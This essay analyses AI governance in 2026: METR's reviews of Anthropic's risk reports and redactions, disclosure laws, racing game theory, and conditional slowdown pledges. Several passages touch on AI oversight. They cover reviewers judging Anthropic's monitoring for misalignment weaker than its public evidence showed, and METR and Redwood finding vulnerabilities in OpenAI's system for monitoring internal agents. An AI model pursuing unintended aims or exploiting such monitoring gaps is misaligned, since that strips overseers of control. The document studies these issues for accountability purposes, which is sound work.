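METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026 Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) promised a new review if the public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

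In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR had seen some of the non-public evidence behind the report through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to withhold it.

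Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, led to two further reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

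The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so leaving them out made Anthropic look better. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

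### What METR saw in the autumn of 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further, because METR gathered its own evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

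They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Part of this conclusion rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

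Readers cannot see most of the rest of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withheld key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

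Readers can check the trend in the scores of Anthropic's released models, but they may reach a different conclusion from METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models make this argument hard to defend, so outsiders depended on the evaluators to learn that the faster pace had continued.

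The assessment also revealed how much Anthropic's public wording had left out. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was only just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

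Both phrases were consistent with the private estimate. But an official would have been more likely to assume there was time to spare after reading "not yet by a factor of 2" than after reading "roughly two, and possibly more". METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

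Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, as Brinsa reports. This defense is stronger for estimates of algorithmic progress, which might point a rival towards methods worth copying, than for an account of the bottlenecks. That account might also help a rival, but a government would need it to judge whether the acceleration was about to fade or grow. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

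### When more disclosure raises the risk

McCandlish's worry about helping rivals has a counterpart in game theory. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

In their model, each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. How much safety a team will give up to win depends on its enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much as its own.

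Suppose two teams each have an enmity of 1 and a level of skill that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either level of skill, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both levels, the weaker team will give up all safety if it can win by doing so. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2. Two randomly chosen levels of skill differ by a third on average, so the stronger team's safety level averages a third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

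The model also covers a third situation, in which each team knows only its own skill. Working out the two-team race for different assumptions gives these chances of disaster:

| Assumptions | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill from 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill from 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill from 0 to 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

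Ignorance is safest in every row, but real developers know their own progress. The last two columns are therefore the useful ones to compare, since a disclosure rule would move companies from one to the other. Learning about the rival makes no difference on average in the first race, makes the second safer and makes the third more dangerous. In the third race, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so a team that knows only its own skill usually has little to gain from taking risks, but if the two teams discover that they are close, both have a reason to take them.

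The model is simplified to one round and one winner, and it assumes that a slightly better team is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this last assumption, so that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that teams can be more careful when disclosure reveals that they are far apart, but become more reckless when it reveals that they are level. Disclosure is harmful overall only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes a team much more likely to win.

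Whether disclosure is dangerous therefore depends partly on how long a lead in AI lasts. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge leaks within months, the race is less decisive and openness should usually help. If self-improving AI can turn a small lead into a permanent one, rivals might be safer not knowing how close they are.

None of these models tests Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions. They concern knowledge of who is ahead, but the company was worried about rivals learning how to go faster. METR's assessment gave competitors a rough figure for how fast Anthropic was moving and withheld much of the explanation. A rival close behind could have taken the figure as a reason to hurry, even without learning anything about how to do so.

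Neither model distinguishes evidence about safety from other disclosures. If Lab A shows Lab B a better way to detect deception in an AI model, Lab B can become safer without losing time and learns little about Lab A's position. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly through publication, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that companies' public documents often lack the detail another company would need to copy a practice.

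### What companies have to disclose

Lawmakers who write disclosure laws have to decide which secrets companies may keep. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

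| | Companies publish | They may withhold | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report with a summary of its risk assessments | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | State emergency officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office receives incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
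| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | The EU's AI Office receives the full documents, except where national security law forbids it |

The main difference is in the last column. A company that redacts a document under SB 53 has to keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It does not automatically have to show anyone the original, but having to keep it discourages misleading redactions, since an investigator might later compare the two versions. European officials can compare them as soon as they receive the documents.

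The laws also cover different things from METR's November assessment. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are useful because a model can speed up research inside a company long before its release. But the company writes them, and "not yet by a factor of 2" would be an acceptable sentence in one. A regulator that receives only the company's summary could be misled in the same way as the public.

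Disclosure duties can also discourage companies from looking for risks they would then have to disclose. PulseAugur reports that METR acknowledged this problem in a preliminary proposal on what companies should share. METR suggested several levels of disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Requiring companies to run particular tests would address the problem more directly, because they could not then avoid disclosure by staying ignorant.

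### Measuring transparency

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known measure of how much AI companies disclose. It scores companies from 0 to 100 by checking whether they disclose each of 100 kinds of information about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. In December 2025 the average score for 13 companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

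| Company | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

Part of the fall came about because the researchers changed which companies they covered and made many of the criteria more demanding. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is still large. IBM scored 95, so a company can satisfy almost every criterion, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and has fewer secrets that its rivals would want.

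A high score wouldn't necessarily help someone decide whether to slow down. The index gives credit for disclosing where training data came from, which matters a great deal to authors but very little to Lab B. It also measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is true. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is more relevant because it grades companies on their safety practices as well as their disclosures about those practices. Its highest grade in December 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so a company that did badly could dismiss the grade as advocacy. Neither index would have detected the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, because both rely mainly on what companies say in public or choose to tell the graders.

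### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff could use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic did have that veto over the October review. A right to redact can still have much of the same effect as a veto, as the November assessment showed.

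Gyges (2026) had already answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff.

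The events of the next two months support some of these charges more than others. METR's ties to Anthropic did not stop it from publishing findings that embarrassed the company, or from disclosing that one member of the assessment team had received and declined a job offer there. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The staff shortage seems real, since the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff cannot examine much of a company as large as Anthropic. METR also neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

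The charge about authority has the best evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. A rival deciding whether to believe in Anthropic's slower pace would have very much wanted to know this split. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's questions.

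METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It depends on many of them, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided access and free use of their models. It has still published its disagreements with Anthropic, which makes its agreement with the company more informative.

Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Its criteria include expertise and independence, and exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture announced in 2025 that it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude for its clients. Even if it owns no shares in Anthropic, that business relationship could make it reluctant to offend the company. A public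 body could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies, or by requiring companies to choose from a list it had approved. The legal duty to host evaluators in Amodei's outline would at least stop a company from refusing them altogether.

Access to one company at one time also has limits. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so readers have only the company's word for it.

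### Whether a verdict is enough to act on

Cotra doubts that verification should come first, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She thinks outsiders should investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much evidence as they can. Scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also tell a thorough evaluator from one that is friendly to the company, which is very hard when evaluators publish only a verdict.

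METR's headline figure is good enough to show that a government review of its rules is urgent, but it is a poor basis for setting the deadline. Suppose a government wants to finish the review before models improve by as much as they used to in a year. It has six months if progress is twice as fast as before, about nine if it is 1.3 times as fast, and four if it is three times as fast. To choose a deadline, officials would want to know whether progress was about to meet a bottleneck, but Anthropic withheld that detail, among others.

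News reports can also omit the qualifications attached to a figure. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and METR considered the link to broader abilities uncertain. Someone who read only AP's summary might think that all of Anthropic's work had doubled in speed.

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not whether the company was keeping a promise about its pace, which is what Lab B needs to know about Lab A. If both labs had agreed on a limit, an evaluator could confirm that Lab A had stayed within it while revealing almost nothing about Lab A's methods. This would work only if the labs had settled beforehand what the evaluator would measure and both trusted its judgment. Without an agreed limit, the evaluator has to explain its reasoning, which contains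 most of the secrets.

### Telling governments in confidence

Confidential reports to governments could solve part of the problem, because officials do not compete with developers and can compare several companies' secrets without passing them on. Governments can also compel companies to answer. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full METR report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

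The companies have some reason to be reluctant. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a company cannot take back a training method once a rival has learned it. Officials may also lack the expertise to interpret raw data that, according to METR, even Anthropic's researchers could plausibly interpret in several ways. And the public still couldn't check evidence that was shared confidentially. If a ministry restricted a model on the basis of a secret report, voters and foreign governments would have to trust the ministry as they now have to trust METR.

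On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and was still assessing that trade-off.

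Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

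## Explaining conditional promises and incentive schemes

A rival that had read all of METR's assessment would know how fast Anthropic was moving, but not whether Anthropic would slow down if others did. A company that offers to slow down if others do is making a conditional commitment, a promise to act if a stated condition holds. Two developers can make this offer in the same words, but one might keep it while the other breaks it because it would gain more by racing while its rival slowed down.

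### The same promise from two kinds of developer

Suppose Lab A and Lab B must each decide whether to slow down or race, and neither can see the other's choice in time to respond. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Lab A, counting profit, safety and whatever else it cares about. Lab B faces the same kind of choice.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 4 | 0 |
| Lab A races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

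Lab A would rather both labs slow down than both race, and its worst outcome is to slow down alone. Its payoff from racing while its rival slows down is still unspecified. A developer that gets 3 in that case, perhaps because it thinks the extra profit isn't worth the extra danger, is a reciprocator. One that gets 5, perhaps because it expects to win the whole market, is an opportunist.

If Lab B slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to Lab A. If Lab A is a reciprocator, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing down is at least as good as racing once p reaches two thirds. If Lab A thinks there is an 80% chance that Lab B will slow down, slowing down is worth 3.2 to it and racing 2.8, so it slows down. At 50%, slowing down is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. Two reciprocators are in an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident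 enough that the other will.

If Lab B slows down with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p to an opportunist, and slowing down is worth 4p. Racing is worth more for any value of p. Even an opportunist certain that Lab B would slow down would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Two opportunists are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

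An opportunist still has a good reason to say "we would slow down if the others did". If Lab B believes it and slows down, the opportunist gets 5 instead of 2. A reciprocator that has privately decided to race would also gain if Lab B slowed down, getting 3 instead of 2. Lab B therefore learns little from the statement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the developers' position in July 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The games differ in whether a leading developer would rather join a general slowdown or exploit it, and developers have strong reason to say they would join, whichever is true.

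Reciprocators can also fail to cooperate with each other. Suppose both labs are reciprocators, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is an opportunist. Each then sees at most a 60% chance that the other will slow down, which is below the two thirds a reciprocator needs, so both race and get 2 instead of 4. Each may then take the other's behavior as proof that its suspicion was justified. Cooperation is harder with more rivals. If a slowdown works only when four other developers all join, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four join is about 66%, just under the two-thirds threshold.

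The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure a real company's preferences this precisely. Duettmann and colleagues noted that actors need different incentives to coordinate depending on whether they pursue AGI for long-term profit, intellectual progress or the good of the world. A fine might turn a profit-seeking opportunist into a reciprocator, while idealists might change their minds only if they saw evidence that racing would harm the people they hope to help.

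### What penalties and rewards change

An opportunist would keep its promise if the expected penalty for breaking it were large enough. Suppose the labs agree that whoever races while the other slows down must pay a penalty. An expected penalty of 1.5 lowers an opportunist's payoff from racing while the other lab slows down from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets if both slow down. Any expected penalty above 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. An expected penalty of 2 lowers the payoff to 3, the same as the reciprocator's. The opportunist then slows down under the same condition as the reciprocator, when it thinks Lab B is at least two thirds likely to slow down. With a penalty of 1.5, that threshold is 80%.

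The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have any effect, and a penalty of 8 gives an expected penalty of 2. Better inspection therefore allows smaller penalties. A company that explains its promise to a rival has to describe both the penalty and the chance of being caught, because even a large fine has no effect if it can never be triggered.

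Another kind of incentive rewards developers for going first. In his November essay, Amodei described a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If such benefits raised the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 1, a reciprocator would slow down once it was 50% confident that its rival would too, instead of 67%, but an opportunist would still race. Amodei's method may therefore help developers that already want to cooperate, but praise and recruits would have to be worth a great deal to make an opportunist slow down.

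### Five things a listener has to be told

Before Lab B can estimate these quantities, Lab A has to tell it five things: the trigger that starts the slowdown, the measure that distinguishes slowing down from carrying on, the judge who decides whether the trigger and the measure have been met, the end condition, and the penalty for breaking the promise. The first four determine whether Lab B could notice cheating, and the penalty determines whether Lab A would gain from cheating.

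| Promise | Trigger | Measure | Judge | End condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Stop competing, start assisting | Not named | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow down | Slow down or temporarily pause | Not named | Not stated | None |
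| OpenAI's "Critical" pledge | A model reaches the company's highest risk level | Pause development | OpenAI | Better controls are in place | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | No use of the model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic | 14 days have passed | None |

The most precise part of the clause in OpenAI's charter is its typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But this is a forecast, and the charter does not specify whose forecast counts. Suppose Anthropic put its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, and OpenAI put it at 45%. Both estimates could be honest, but Anthropic would expect help while OpenAI went on competing. Even if OpenAI accepted Anthropic's forecast, it could deny that Anthropic was "value-aligned". A rival therefore could not tell from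 the charter whether OpenAI would soon stop competing.

The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society for the company, was more open about what its June statement lacked. According to Felstead, the Institute wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and it acknowledged that no existing institution had both the power and the expertise to rule out a model as too dangerous. But the statement's central sentence begins "we expect that we would slow down". If every condition were met and Anthropic carried on, it would have made a wrong prediction but not broken a promise.

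OpenAI has pledged to pause development of any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached it. Nolan reported in July that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, several outside experts believed the models involved might already have crossed this threshold. OpenAI did not confirm it. The next month, the company cited early evidence that a different, forthcoming model might reach the threshold. Outsiders could not tell from these events whether OpenAI had applied its rule strictly or had avoided a finding that would have obliged it to stop. The experts may have been wrong, since most of them had not seen the models.

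### Fourteen days alone, sixty for everyone

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic made promises that outsiders can describe much more exactly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

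These promises are unconditional, so no rival has to act first. Their weakness is that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic decides what counts as advancing the frontier. Anthropic will also extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, but it has not published what would satisfy it.

Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presented the difference as a sign of the pressure on developers from investors and competitors. A company willing to reciprocate would accept a short wait alone and a longer one if its rivals did the same. A leading company would also act this way if it wanted to impose on its rivals a delay it had mostly avoided. Anthropic could make its motive clearer by promising to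 wait 60 days as soon as named rivals did the same, although its lawyers would have to consider whether a rival's reply created an agreement.

The wait matters more when a developer trains new frontier models more often. If it does so every 180 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for about 8% of the time before its successor arrives. A 60-day wait raises this to a third, and a 90-day wait to half. Research would slow by less than these fractions, since staff could keep using the previous model during the wait.

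The training delay is probably the larger sacrifice. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay that long would halve a three-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not think the company was sacrificing much, though they may have been reacting to other news.

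### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers also make conditional promises in their safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Several of these promises weaken if a rival is careless.

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it confirms the change in risk, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework states that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

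Anthropic moved furthest from its original position. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a Time article, reported that the company removed this promise when it revised its policy in February. The company now says it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

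The model supports part of Kaplan's reasoning. A developer that slows down whatever its rivals do gets 0 if they race, and an opportunist that knows of its promise will certainly race. But conditional promises can also fail, even when every developer is willing to be careful. Under Anthropic's condition, only a company that considers itself the leader would stop. If OpenAI adopted the same rule and each company believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would stop, even if both thought the danger significant. Under OpenAI's condition, one developer's reckless release could free OpenAI from part of its policy, and a company whose policy depended on OpenAI's could then relax its own.

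A rival still learns more from written conditions than from silence. A rival that reads OpenAI's framework learns that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could lead OpenAI to show less restraint, as well as damage the rival's own reputation. To act on this, the rival would need to know how OpenAI compares safeguards. Otherwise it might release a model it considered well protected, and OpenAI might use the release as an excuse to show less restraint.

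### How voluntary pledges have fared

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

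In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept these promises. They divided each commitment into specific practices and scored all 16 companies on whether there was public evidence of each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

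A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing, since details could help a thief. The scores therefore measure how well outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, and outsiders mostly cannot confirm this for weight security. This is still a serious defect in a promise, because a rival or a government could not tell a company that kept it from one that did not.

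At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments asked companies for something closer to a conditional promise. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments outlined a trigger, a measure and an end condition, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and none faced a penalty for breaking its promise.

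*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or specified the level of capability at which it would stop development.

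These scores measure how good the documents are, not whether companies follow them, and stricter criteria would have lowered every grade. The missing thresholds matter more than the average scores, because a company can hardly break a promise to stop at a threshold it never clearly set.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what can happen when a company is accused of breaking its promises. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 but published a report on its safety tests only weeks later, explaining that it had considered the release "experimental". That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them. The answer depended on whether an experimental public release counts as deployment, and the companies that made the commitments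 had not appointed anyone to decide. The parliamentarians' reading seems more natural, since an experimental model can be misused as easily as a finished one, but Google lost little by rejecting it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the same weakness. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

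Suppose a signatory releases a model without outside tests. To show a breach, a critic has to prove that outside tests were appropriate, and the evidence for that is largely inside the company. The company can answer that its own tests found nothing worrying. If the Call had required outside tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the critic would need to know only how much computing power was used in training and when the tests took place. Fewer companies might then have signed. It's too early to judge whether signatories will keep the Call's promises, and the wording may make it hard to judge later.

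Vague pledges may still lead to firmer ones. Duettmann and colleagues recommended cooperating early on concrete, low-stakes matters to set precedents for later. The Seoul commitments probably did this, since they led companies to write frameworks that legislators could then make mandatory. But a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute thought the voluntary stage had lasted long enough. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

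### Replacing mutual promises with a duty

A law changes the calculation more than a penalty in an agreement between companies, because it can punish racing whatever anyone else does, while the agreement only punishes a company for racing while its partner slows down. Suppose the expected fine for racing is 2.5. An opportunist that expects Lab B to race gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 from racing and 0 from slowing down, so it slows down. If it expects Lab B to slow down, it gets 2.5 from racing and 4 from slowing down, so it still slows down. In this example, any expected fine above 2 makes slowing down better whatever Lab B does.

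Lab A would then have to explain itself to a regulator instead of to Lab B, and the regulator would have to explain its rules. The American proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how they divide the explaining between labs and regulators.

| Proposal | Who would explain | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government | Which tools for pacing AI it would support | Other governments and developers |
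| Amodei's outline, November | Developers at or near the frontier | The risks of each model, from the start of training or internal use | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Whether their safeguards are adequate | A licensed verification organisation, which reports urgent dangers to the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Why a model is safe enough to release | Independent verifiers and a new regulator |
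| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | How a model meets government standards, and how fast capabilities are growing | Government evaluators inside the company |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the least. It stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language.

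Nolan called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause but did not want a pause. Officials could not tell from the letter which tools to fund, or whether any signatory's employer would accept limits once the tools existed. Employees cannot bind their companies in any case. But the letter did show officials that pacing had support across rival firms, which no single company could have shown them.

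The letter also led to a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes as a direct response to the letter. By then, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures. The bill would direct CAISI, the government's center for AI standards, to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves. This would give the government its own measure of the trend that worried the signatories, but no power to act on it.

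### Amodei's outline

Amodei's November outline goes further than the letter because it would let authorities block training or deployment when a model reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess a model's risks before release and every time they began to train it or use it internally. He also wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside each company.

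The outline supplies much of what Anthropic's June statement lacked. It names a kind of judge and specifies how the waiting period is measured and when it ends. A developer that wanted to know whether Anthropic would accept a strict common rule could learn more from it than from any earlier promise. But the wait is triggered when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and a legislator would have to decide what counts. If the threshold were too high, a company could avoid the wait by releasing several smaller improvements.

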